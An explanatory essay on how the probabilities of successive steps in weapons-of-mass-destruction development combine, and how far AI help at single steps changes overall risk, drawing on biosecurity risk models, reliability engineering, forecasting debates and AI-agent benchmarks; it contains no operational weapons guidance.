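# Multi-step weapons development: how the odds of each step combine, and whether AI help at single steps changes the overall risk

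## What does it mean to say that every step must succeed?

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons that can kill very large numbers of people. To build and use one, a lone individual, group or state must acquire materials, make the weapon, deliver it and avoid detection throughout. Failure at any of these steps can end the attempt. Analysts often estimate the risk with a chain model, in which they multiply the probability of success at each step to get the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. AI systems can now help with some of the steps, and people disagree sharply about how much that help changes the overall risk.

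*Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous Substack writer eurydicelives, puts the sceptical case plainly. It argues that laboratory biology is nothing like a factory line, because cultures die, materials are expensive, suppliers want to know who is buying, and "multiple steps have a failure rate above 10%". Each purchase and each month of work also gives a vendor, colleague or neighbour a chance to notice. Under the heading "A Large Product of Numbers Less Than One", the writer invites readers to estimate the probability of success at every step, multiply the estimates, and multiply again by the chance of going uncaught the whole time. The writer expects the result to be "a very low probability indeed". AI can explain a protocol or help with a failed experiment, but the writer thinks this barely changes the product because information was never the main obstacle.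 The writer still supports guard rails, and objects mainly to treating biology as one of AI's most serious risks.

The essay claims that the product of the steps' probabilities is tiny and that AI hardly changes it. The first claim is mostly arithmetic, but the essay never does the arithmetic.

### The product rule

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), often written as a percentage. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has already happened. Take 100 invented attempts at a three-step project. Fifty get through acquiring. Of those fifty, twenty get through making, which is 40%. Of those twenty, ten get through delivering, which is 50%. Ten attempts in 100 succeed, and the same answer comes from multiplying: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. For any number of steps n, the rule is

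P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where P is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds and each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have.

The twenty who get as far as delivering are probably more skilled, better funded or more patient than the original 100 were on average, so their odds at the last step are better than the average starter's would have been. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common risk thresholds across AI companies, makes the same point for biology: a team that clears one laboratory stage is more likely to clear the next, because both draw on the same practical skill. Multiplying the steps' probabilities therefore gives the exact overall probability when each is calculated given success at the earlier steps, but the result can be badly wrong when each is an average over all starters.

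Reliability engineers multiply probabilities in the same way for machines whose parts must all work. They conclude that the whole can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, the bottleneck, and is usually less likely. The same is true of weapons development.

The table shows how fast the product falls. The numbers are illustrative, with every step equally likely to succeed.

| Chance at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
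|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The sceptic's intuition is right about the bottom rows, where ten steps with even odds all succeed about one time in a thousand. The essay's one number is a failure rate just above 10%, which is closest to the 90% row. In that row, ten steps still have a 35% chance of all succeeding, and it takes 44 steps to push the chance below 1%, so overall success becomes very unlikely only if the chain is very long.

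That doesn't refute the essay, but its argument now depends more on the steps where an untrained person would do far worse than 90%, and on the risk of getting caught. The risk of detection compounds over time just as the risk of failure compounds over steps. If each month of work carried a 5% chance of discovery (an invented figure), two years of work would go unnoticed only 29% of the time. Someone who passes each of ten steps 90% of the time would then succeed in about 10% of attempts, and someone who passes each step 50% of the time would succeed in about 0.03%. The essay gives good reasons for thinking most people are like the second person, but no figures. The essay's own 10% figure also seems to describe laboratory procedures that people repeat when they fail, and repeating a step changes its odds.

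Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* includes two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Each expert started with a large pool of people and multiplied it by the fraction that would pass each filter. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a US research organisation, started with roughly 100,000 academic biologists and filtered for skill, equipment and know-how, which left 6,000 to 10,000. Including the private sector could raise that by half or triple it. Michael Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He estimated that one in ten had the specialist knowledge, one in ten of those had the equipment, and one in a hundred of those had long unsupervised access to a laboratory, which left 40 to 70 people.

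So two experts who both think the work is hard gave estimates that differ by a factor of about a hundred. According to Olvera, they disagreed mainly about how difficult one technical stage is and whether anyone would notice months of covert laboratory use. Multiplying the odds of each step doesn't reduce such disagreements, because a hundredfold error in one factor makes the result wrong by the same amount.

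### The chain model in biosecurity

Later writers on AI and biology most often borrow the simple "risk chain" for biological events from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), which predates the current argument. Sandberg and Nelson used the chain to ask whether the likely culprit would be a hobbyist, a disgruntled researcher or a government. They assumed that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so that weak actors nearly always fail, strong ones nearly always pass, and the odds change quickly in between. They also assumed that power is distributed by a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

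When weak actors outnumber powerful ones but are less likely to pass each step, the number of steps determines which group is more likely to produce a successful attack. In an invented example, there are 1,000 weak actors for every powerful one, and a weak actor passes each step 10% of the time while a powerful one passes 90% of the time. If an attack takes one step, the weak actors together produce about 111 successes for every one by the powerful actor. At three steps, the two sides are nearly level. At four steps, the powerful actor is between six and seven times as likely as the weak actors combined to be the source of a success, and at six steps, more than 500 times as likely.

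Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern using smooth curves. If an event occurs, the perpetrator is most likely a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps shrinks, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. They also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on every actor. Their model shows how the odds behave if its assumptions hold, but it includes no measured success rates for real steps.

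People now use this idea to argue about particular AI systems. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a legal and technical argument about ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. The paper judges that access to ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in its version of the chain easier, though it acknowledges that this count is subjective. It cites Sandberg and Nelson for the idea that easier steps in effect shorten the chain. But a step drops out only when its probability of success gets close to 1. A step that goes from 10% to 20% is easier but still fails 80% of the time.

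In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), Matthew Walsh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, divides an attack into five steps: planning, acquiring, making, turning the result into a usable weapon, and delivering it. For each scenario, he gives every step two probabilities, one for an actor without AI and one for an actor with it. The steps and consequences are the same in both cases. He multiplies the step probabilities in each case, and the difference between the two products is the effect of AI.

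Walsh took his data from an experiment by OpenAI. A hundred participants each wrote answers to five planning tasks that roughly match the five steps. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use a chatbot. Biosecurity experts scored each answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh used the spread of those scores as a stand-in for the probability of success at each step. He drew a value for each step, multiplied the five values, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average product was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. He then assumed a notional 100,000 deaths per successful attack, which gives 500 expected deaths per scenario without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

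The overall chance more than tripled, though no single step needed to change much. Five equally likely steps would give the same result if each step's chance of success rose from about 35% to about 44%. OpenAI's researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Multiplying small gains, each of which could have been due to chance, produced a large overall gain and also increased the uncertainty.

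I would be wrong to read the 0.017 as anyone's chance of carrying out an attack, and Walsh does not read it that way.

Walsh treats writing a plan and carrying it out as distinct abilities, and calls the exercise theoretical. An accuracy score of 8 out of 10 means that an answer covered most of the key points, not that someone following it would succeed eight times in ten. In a separate qualitative table, based only on his own judgement, Walsh rates planning as the step an unskilled actor is most likely to complete and the three steps after it as the least likely.

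The number of steps is partly arbitrary. The first version of *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) had six, the later version has five, and Anterola and colleagues use a different set of six. Merging two steps doesn't change the overall probability if the merged step gets the product of the two old probabilities. But if someone applies a standard figure such as 90% to every step, the overall probability depends on how many steps they list.

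### Uplift

The gap between Walsh's paired probabilities is an example of uplift, the improvement AI gives over what the same person could do with other tools, such as the internet. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as a ratio, a person's performance with AI divided by the same kind of person's performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people score zero without AI and above zero with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has made a new group of people capable. They recommend comparing people who have ordinary tools, people who also have AI, and the AI working alone.

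A ratio like this fits into a chain model only if "performance" is a success rate, because doubling a quality score doesn't necessarily double the chance that a step works. A ratio also doesn't show the starting point. In Walsh's exercise the overall chance rose by 1.2 percentage points, but readers will probably be more alarmed if the same change is described as a 3.4-fold increase.

People also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND researchers count any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for changes between versions of a model. The comparison point varies too. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, a much weaker baseline than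 today's internet.

### Three quantities that people confuse

If ten independent steps each have a 50% chance of success, an attempt has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The risk to the public also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a given year rises with the number of attempts. If N separate attempts start in a year, each with chance P of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, which is close to N × P when the result is small. For example, using invented figures, 20 attempts a year with a 0.1% chance each would give about a 2% chance of at least one success that year.

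Anterola and colleagues calculate total expected harm as Risk = N × P × H, where H is the expected harm from one successful attack. With 20 attempts a year (N), a 0.1% chance that each succeeds (P), and an invented figure of 100,000 deaths per success (H), the result is 2,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years. Nobody dies in about 98 years out of 100, but the death toll in the others is very large.

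Walsh's figures of 500 and 1,700 deaths are expected harm per attempt, so converting them to deaths per year requires the number of attempts per year, N. Righetti (2025) supplies an attempt rate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is about 0.15%, and that it would rise to about 1% if AI systems became good at coaching people through both laboratory work and attack planning and nobody added safeguards. Expected deaths would also rise roughly sevenfold, from about 2,000 a year to about 14,000, because he holds the deaths per epidemic fixed. All of these estimates have wide ranges.

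AI might raise P by helping at a step, raise N by persuading more people that an attempt is worth making, or raise H by making a successful attack worse. The essay's argument is almost entirely about P. Even if it is right that P is very small, the yearly chance can't be calculated without an estimate of N, and the expected harm can't be calculated without estimates of both N and H.

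## How far can AI help at one step change the odds of the whole?

Suppose an AI system raises the chance that one step succeeds from p to u × p and leaves the other steps unchanged. The chance P that the whole attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of each step, so it rises to u × P. Doubling the chance of any one step therefore doubles the chance of the whole attempt, however many steps there are and however small P was.

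Because no probability can exceed 1, u can't exceed 1/p. A step that works 80% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.25, while one that works 5% of the time can improve by a factor of up to 20. Even perfect help at an easy step therefore changes the overall odds little, but help at the bottleneck can change them a lot.

The table works this out for two invented chains of ten steps.

| Chain | Change | Overall chance | Multiplied by |
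|---|---|---|---|
| Even chain: ten steps at 80% | None | 11% | |
| | One step to 100% | 13% | 1.25 |
| | All ten steps to 90% | 35% | 3.2 |
| Bottleneck chain: nine steps at 90%, one at 5% | None | 1.9% | |
| | One strong step to 100% | 2.2% | 1.1 |
| | All nine strong steps to 100% | 5% | 2.6 |
| | Weak step to 50% | 19% | 10 |
| | Weak step to 100% | 39% | 20 |

In the even chain, an AI system that made one step certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success by less than three percentage points, which a sceptic could fairly call marginal. In the bottleneck chain, help with any one of the nine strong steps would also be marginal, but help with the weak step could matter much more. Even if AI made all nine strong steps certain to succeed, the attempt would still fail 95% of the time. Raising the weak step's chance of success from 5% to 10% would increase the overall chance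 more than making six of the strong steps certain.

Engineers use this arithmetic to decide which part of a machine to fix. *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability theory by Rausand, describes Birnbaum's measure, the rate at which the reliability of the whole changes as the reliability of one component changes. For a chain, it equals the product of the other steps' probabilities of success. In the bottleneck chain, that is 0.39 for the weak step and 0.02 for each strong one, so an extra percentage point at the weak step raises the chance of overall success 18 times as much as one at a strong step.

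Rausand also defines a component's "improvement potential", the gain from making it perfect. Since perfect components rarely exist, he adds a "credible" version that uses the best reliability realistically available. The credible version suits AI better because the relevant success rate is the one a person could reach with current systems.

His advice on data also applies here. He recommends making rough estimates, finding the components that matter most, and spending most of the effort on getting good numbers for those. If an analyst estimates a step's chance of success at 90% and the truth is 85%, the overall estimate is about 6% too high. If the analyst estimates it at 5% and the truth is 10%, the real risk is double the estimate.

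### Small gains at every step

A protein-design tool might help with one or two steps. A general-purpose chatbot could plausibly help a little with nearly all of them, and then the gains multiply. If each of n steps goes from p to p′, the overall chance grows by a factor of

(p′/p)ⁿ

In the even chain, raising every step from 80% to 90% multiplies each step's chance of success by only 1.125, but over ten steps it multiplies the overall chance by about 3.2. Raising every step to only 82% gives an overall chance of 13.7%, slightly more than perfecting one step does.

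Gains that small are very hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 80% to 82% at one step. Null results at single steps therefore can't rule out a meaningful overall effect, since ten ordinary trials in a row could find "no significant uplift" while the overall chance rose by more than a quarter. Multiplying statistically insignificant gains can't establish such an effect either, because the noise compounds too, as it may have done in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*.

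### The O-ring model

Economists have studied the same kind of product in factories and restaurants. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer writes a firm's expected output as

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

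k is the firm's capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, n is the number of tasks, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value.

Because the q's multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others are already good. A firm with excellent workers in every other job will therefore bid the most for an excellent worker in the remaining job. Small differences in skill also produce large differences in output, which Kremer offers as one reason productivity differs so much between rich and poor countries. Within a single production chain, a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones, such as one good chef with two mediocre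 ones.

Applied to weapons, the model suggests that the same AI help adds far more risk when the person receiving it is skilled. Suppose an expert has a 90% chance of passing each of nine steps, a novice has a 50% chance, and AI raises the chance of passing the tenth step from 40% to 80% for both. The expert's overall chance rises from about 15% to 31%, and the novice's from about 0.08% to 0.16%. Both chances double, but the expert gains about 200 times as many percentage points.

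However, an expert probably starts above 40% on a step where a chatbot's advice would help, and the chance of passing a step can't exceed 100%. If the expert already passes it 90% of the time, even perfect help can multiply the overall chance by only 1.11, while a novice who passes it 5% of the time could gain up to twentyfold. So AI will tend to raise the overall chance by the largest factor for people who lack a skill, and by the most percentage points for people who lack only one skill.

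The calculations so far hold the other steps fixed when AI improves one. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, drops that assumption. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can use the freed time to do the rest better. In the even chain, suppose AI perfects one step and the saved time lifts each of the other nine from 80% to 82%. The overall chance is then about 17%, rather than the 13% from the simple calculation. Saving hours of reading helps a lot if the worker was short of time, but not if the work is held up until a supplier approves an order.

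### What long AI tasks show about compounding

Researchers can test the arithmetic on AI agents because nobody can safely run hundreds of weapons attempts. These agents are systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the product rule to work out how long a task a model can finish. If the model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

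H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing one of 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long, so tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

This result holds for very long chains of very reliable steps. On a ten-step chain, the same improvement raises the overall chance from 90% to 99%, a modest gain. The result applies to weapons development only if an analyst counts every small procedure as a separate step, and an untrained person's accuracy on those steps is unlikely to be close to 99%.

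The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct a mistake. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that matched words to numbers, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word, but accuracy on individual turns got worse as the task went on, and even the best model in this part of the study fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, except for those that reason at length before answering. The best of these reasoning models in 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps in one go.

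*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests multiplication more directly. It gave 19 models jobs on simulated web services, both as single subtasks and as chains of up to 20. It then multiplied each model's success rates on the single subtasks and compared the product with the model's actual success rate on the chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so multiplication predicts a success rate of about 35% on 20-subtask chains, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Across all the models, on the chains without suspected grading problems, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

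Part of that gap is an artefact of the grading. The grader checked only the final subtask of a chain and the earlier subtasks that later work depended on, so a model could complete a chain without passing every check it faced on single subtasks. Wan and colleagues think the rest of the gap is real, because a model that handles the early subtasks in a given environment tends to handle the later ones too.

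The failures were also very uneven. Of the 219 failed runs on those 20-subtask chains, 169 did the work correctly but submitted a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those came from two simulated environments. That looks much more like the bottleneck chain than the even one. The average accuracy per step would not show that fixing one problem in those two environments could remove most of the failures.

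*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents and found that one wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Help that prevents an early mistake can therefore prevent several later ones. An analyst who uses an average success rate for each step will miss this effect.

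It can also be hard to tell which step needs help. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace where the error began in 95 failed agent runs. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through but didn't show until most of the run had passed. An observer who blamed the step where the run visibly broke down would often have picked the wrong step.

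*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems true for weapons too. The formula u × P is a sensible starting point, but the real effect of help at one step can be larger or smaller if the steps affect each other.

### Large relative increases and small absolute ones

Raising the chance of success from 0.001% to 0.01% is a tenfold increase that adds 9 successes per 100,000 attempts, while raising it from 20% to 30% is only a 1.5-fold increase but adds 10,000.

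The increase in expected harm depends on the absolute change in the overall chance of success. If that chance rises from P to P′, with N attempts a year and harm H per success, the extra expected harm per year is N × H × (P′ − P). Even a tiny absolute change can be serious if H is enormous. Assuming, for illustration, 20 attempts a year and a million deaths per success, the tenfold increase above, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, adds 1,800 expected deaths a year. Absolute changes probably also matter more than relative ones to would-be attackers. Few people would start a project because of that tenfold increase, but a rise from 2% to 19% might tempt some of them, which would also raise the attempt rate.

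Relative changes in the overall odds are much easier to measure than absolute ones. If people in a trial pass a step 20% of the time without AI and 40% of the time with it, the chance of completing every step doubles, provided the odds of the other steps stay the same. This is true whether the overall chance started at 10% or one in a million, so researchers don't need to know the odds of the other steps. But to tell whether the doubling is disastrous or negligible, they need to know the overall chance without AI.

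Much of the disagreement about AI and biology arises because some people are discussing how likely an attack is, while others are discussing how much AI changes that likelihood. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that getting information is only an early stage of an attack, and that someone must still make and release something harmful. It concludes that the likelihood of an attack may remain low even if AI improves access to information. This conclusion is about the absolute likelihood, which could have tripled and still be low. The paper also calls for analysis of the whole chain, which is the only way to find out whether the likelihood has risen that much.

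### Two slogans

AI help at one step can substantially raise the odds of the whole if that step is a bottleneck that AI can substantially relieve. It matters little if the step was already easy, if AI barely improves it, or if some other step is so unlikely to succeed that the total stays negligible. Many sceptics argue, in effect, that one step does not matter, and eurydicelives's essay relies heavily on how small the overall probability is. But a small overall probability is no evidence that one step does not matter, since making one step ten times as likely to succeed makes the whole ten times as likely, whatever the starting odds.

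The sceptic needs a claim about where the bottleneck lies. The essay says that for people with laboratory access, "information and training are not the bottleneck". If so, AI that supplies information and training can't do much for them. But the essay's other example is an angry teenager who lacks money, materials and practical competence, and for him know-how is one of several weak steps.

Suppose a weapons developer has a 5% chance of success at each of two steps and a 90% chance at each of eight others. The overall chance of success is about 0.1%. Perfect help at one weak step raises it to 2%, and perfect help at both raises it to 43%. After the first improvement, the risk has risen twentyfold, but the developer will still almost certainly fail. The remaining weak step therefore matters a great deal.

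The opposite slogan, "any uplift raises the risk in proportion", follows from the formula u × P only under strict conditions. The uplift must be a ratio of success rates, not of test scores or working times. The other steps, the number of attempts and the harm per success must stay the same. The uplift must also reach the people who account for the risk. If experts account for 95% of the baseline risk and novices for 5%, and AI triples only the novices' chances, the total risk rises by 10%.

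Help at one step may also not raise the total proportionally when attackers operate continuously. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* concludes that an AI advance will significantly raise the rate of cyberattacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, as long as it doesn't help defenders equally and the extra attacks don't provoke a response that pushes the rate back down. If criminals can break into ten companies a week but can negotiate with only ten, doubling the break-ins doesn't increase the number of negotiations. In a single weapons attempt, by contrast, doubling the chance of one step doubles the chance of the whole, even when another step is just as hard. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, also examine the whole attack chain to find the bottlenecks where AI help would matter most.

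Both slogans fail when one step is impossible. The overall chance is then zero, and help with other steps cannot change that. If AI makes the impossible step possible but unlikely, it creates a new risk. For example, if the 5% step in the bottleneck chain were instead 0% and AI raised it to 1%, the overall chance would go from zero to 0.4%. Probably few steps are truly impossible unless physical law forbids them. But keeping a step at 0.1% limits the risk almost as well, because the overall chance cannot exceed 0.1% even if AI makes every other step certain to succeed.

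Safeguards have an advantage because the 1/p ceiling applies only to increases in a step's success rate. AI can multiply the success rate of a 90% step by at most 1.11, while a safeguard can divide it by ten or a hundred, which reduces the overall chance of success by the same factor. Defenders can therefore greatly reduce the overall chance at any step they can obstruct, including steps that attackers currently find easy.

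## When does multiplying the steps give the wrong answer?

The product rule gives the right answer whenever its input probabilities are right. Critics of chain models argue that people who break an event into many steps tend to choose probabilities that are too low. The argument started with an election forecast, and people now raise it against many kinds of long multiplications, including estimates of the risk from AI.

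### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, as he explains in a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). Multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

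Trump won the nomination, but one such result proves little, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. Better evidence came in March 2016, when Trump had survived four stages and had two to go. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, made this comparison in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He uses that name for the mistake of listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a misleadingly small number. He attributes the mistake to three errors.

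One mistake is to use unconditional probabilities, when each step's probability should assume that the earlier steps succeeded. When Nate Silver estimated Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, he was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. He should have pictured a Trump who had already won early states, because Trump would only reach the later steps if he had. Knowing this rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who imagine a surprise change their minds less than people who live through it.

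Another error is avoiding probabilities near 100%. The market's 74% meant something like a 90% chance of getting the delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. People who had read about overconfidence would have thought those numbers too high. But a forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step can't give a ten-step project more than about a 35% chance, however easy the steps are, and a motivated sceptic can always lower the estimate by listing more steps.

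The last error is ignoring other routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more careful article on the same idea, notes that it did play a part. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that he never had to go through the sixth, a convention fight.

Arbital also grants that a low estimate in 2015 may have been fair. If the first four stages each had about a 41% chance and the last two had a combined chance of 74%, the overall chance would have been about 2%. Someone can therefore correctly give a weapons project a tiny chance of success at the start and still badly underestimate its danger once it has passed the early steps.

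*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) gives a simple way to detect when multiplying the steps makes success look too unlikely. Seventeen candidates ran for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination, and all faced similar hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, there would have been about a two-thirds chance that none of them won, but somebody had to win. Analysts can check a weapons model in a similar way by applying it to projects that succeeded and seeing whether it makes them look nearly impossible.

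Silver later agreed that his number was too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach that range, six equal stages would each need odds of about 70% instead of 50%. In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver (2026) still called his dismissal of Trump's chances the biggest mistake of his career.

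Yudkowsky's warning applies to eurydicelives's suggestion that readers multiply their own estimates for every step. Most readers have never worked in a laboratory, so they will probably guess something near 50% for each step. Multiplying ten such guesses gives a tiny number whether or not the work is hard.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky called a blog post by Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that a person frozen after death would one day be revived, as cryonics intends, by multiplying the odds of some thirty things that must go right. Kaufman addressed the criticisms one by one in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

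His probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote to the original post. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business applied only if society hadn't already collapsed. He had left out other routes because he thought they were negligible, and he put the main one, physical revival instead of scanning the brain, at under 0.1%. He also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the answer had passed a threshold he set in advance, so he wasn't a motivated sceptic.

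He conceded that it is hard to imagine many surprises in a row and update on all of them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated this with Kaufman's numbers, which gave only about a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case revival technology would also be more likely. Kaufman also admitted that his first version had too many catch-all categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons".

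Kaufman still thinks multiplying the steps is a good method. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will get through each stage of a sales process, and he says it works much better than guessing the final figure directly. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied steps all the time.

I wouldn't rely too heavily on those successes. A business can count how many customers pass each stage and correct its estimates, and tournament forecasters find out how accurate they were. Analysts of weapons of mass destruction have very few attempts to count, so a bad estimate for one step can go uncorrected for decades.

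Anyone who accepts every conditional probability in a chain has to accept their product, because the product rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The multiplication therefore can't be the fallacy, and a critic has to identify a number that is too low or a step that isn't necessary. Several people who replied to Yudkowsky complained that the word "fallacy" lets critics avoid doing this.

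### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose one key opens all ten locked doors in a building. Someone with a 50% chance of having the key has a 50% chance of getting through all ten. Multiplying ten 50% chances together, as if the doors were unrelated, gives about one in a thousand. The right calculation uses 50% for the first door and 100% for each of the others, because anyone who opened the first door must have the key.

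Skill works a bit like the key, because it changes the odds of every step. In an invented set of 100,000 attempts at a ten-step project, 1,000 are by skilled actors, who have a 95% chance of passing each step. The other 99,000 are by actors who have a 50% chance at each step. About 599 of the skilled attempts and 97 of the others succeed, so the true success rate is 0.70%.

An analyst who overlooked the two groups would use the starters' average chance of 50.45% for every step. Over ten steps, that gives a 0.11% chance of success, less than a sixth of the correct figure. The average is correct only for the first step, because unskilled actors drop out faster and the remaining group has a higher average chance at each later step.

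| Step | Skilled share of those still trying | Average chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 53% |
| 7 | 32% | 64% |
| 10 | 77% | 84% |

The same mistake of ignoring differences between actors makes the baseline look too small and the uplift from AI look too large. Suppose AI raises the unskilled actors' chance of success at every step from 50% to 60% and does nothing for the skilled ones. The true overall success rate rises from 0.70% to 1.20%, a factor of 1.7. Multiplying the average chance at each step would instead give a rise from 0.11% to 0.64%, a factor of six.

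Success at one step can also lower the odds at the next, as the statistician Peter Bruce points out about political campaigns in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* A weapons project might acquire its materials quickly by buying a lot at once, which could make it easier for the police to find. If that happens often, multiplying the average odds gives an answer that is too high. I suspect skill and money matter more, so that success at one weapons step usually raises the odds at the next, but there have been too few attempts to measure this.

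*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines when Yudkowsky's charge is justified. It argues that people give too much weight to alternative routes and too little to dependence between steps. Even a careful person who tries to use conditional probabilities relies on the same few intuitions for every step. If those intuitions are wrong about the first three steps, they are probably wrong about the fourth too, and it is very hard to imagine having different intuitions.

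The essay also argues that people often break an outcome into a chain of steps because someone else thinks it is much more likely than they do. Each step that succeeds is then evidence that the other person understands the subject better. A trader who has just lost money betting against the market on three companies should hesitate before betting on a fourth, even if the reasons for the new bet are unrelated to the earlier ones. Similarly, a sceptic who imagines a novice getting through several supposedly hard steps in developing a weapon should also imagine having been wrong about what makes the work hard.

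The evidence in the essay is thin. It finds that reviewers of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI takeover who gave high odds at one stage tended to give high odds at the others, but it warns readers to put almost no trust in the statistics. Its author had also seen no good evidence for the common claim that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low in practice. The argument for why this could happen is convincing, but how often it does is unclear.

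### Single guesses and ranges

An analyst may also not know how hard the steps are for anyone. Suppose seven steps all have the same chance of success p, and the analyst knows only that p lies between 10% and 90%, with every value equally likely. The midpoint is 50%, and seven steps at 50% give a 0.8% chance overall. But the average of p⁷ over the whole range is

(0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸) / (8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.067

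or 6.7%, more than eight times as much. If p is really 90%, the project succeeds 48% of the time. If p is really 10%, it succeeds one time in ten million. The average is high because the favourable cases add far more to it than the unfavourable ones can take away.

This happens because all seven steps share one unknown. If the seven values were uncertain separately, so that learning one would not help estimate the others, the average would be 0.8% after all. Real steps probably fall between these cases. For example, nobody knows exactly how far good written advice can replace tacit knowledge, and the answer affects several laboratory steps.

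Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that multiplying best guesses can mislead even when the uncertainties are separate. The paradox is that intelligent life should be common in a galaxy with so many stars, but nobody has found any. People usually make this argument with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Most people enter one best guess for each factor, and Sandberg and colleagues point out that this treats every guess as certain.

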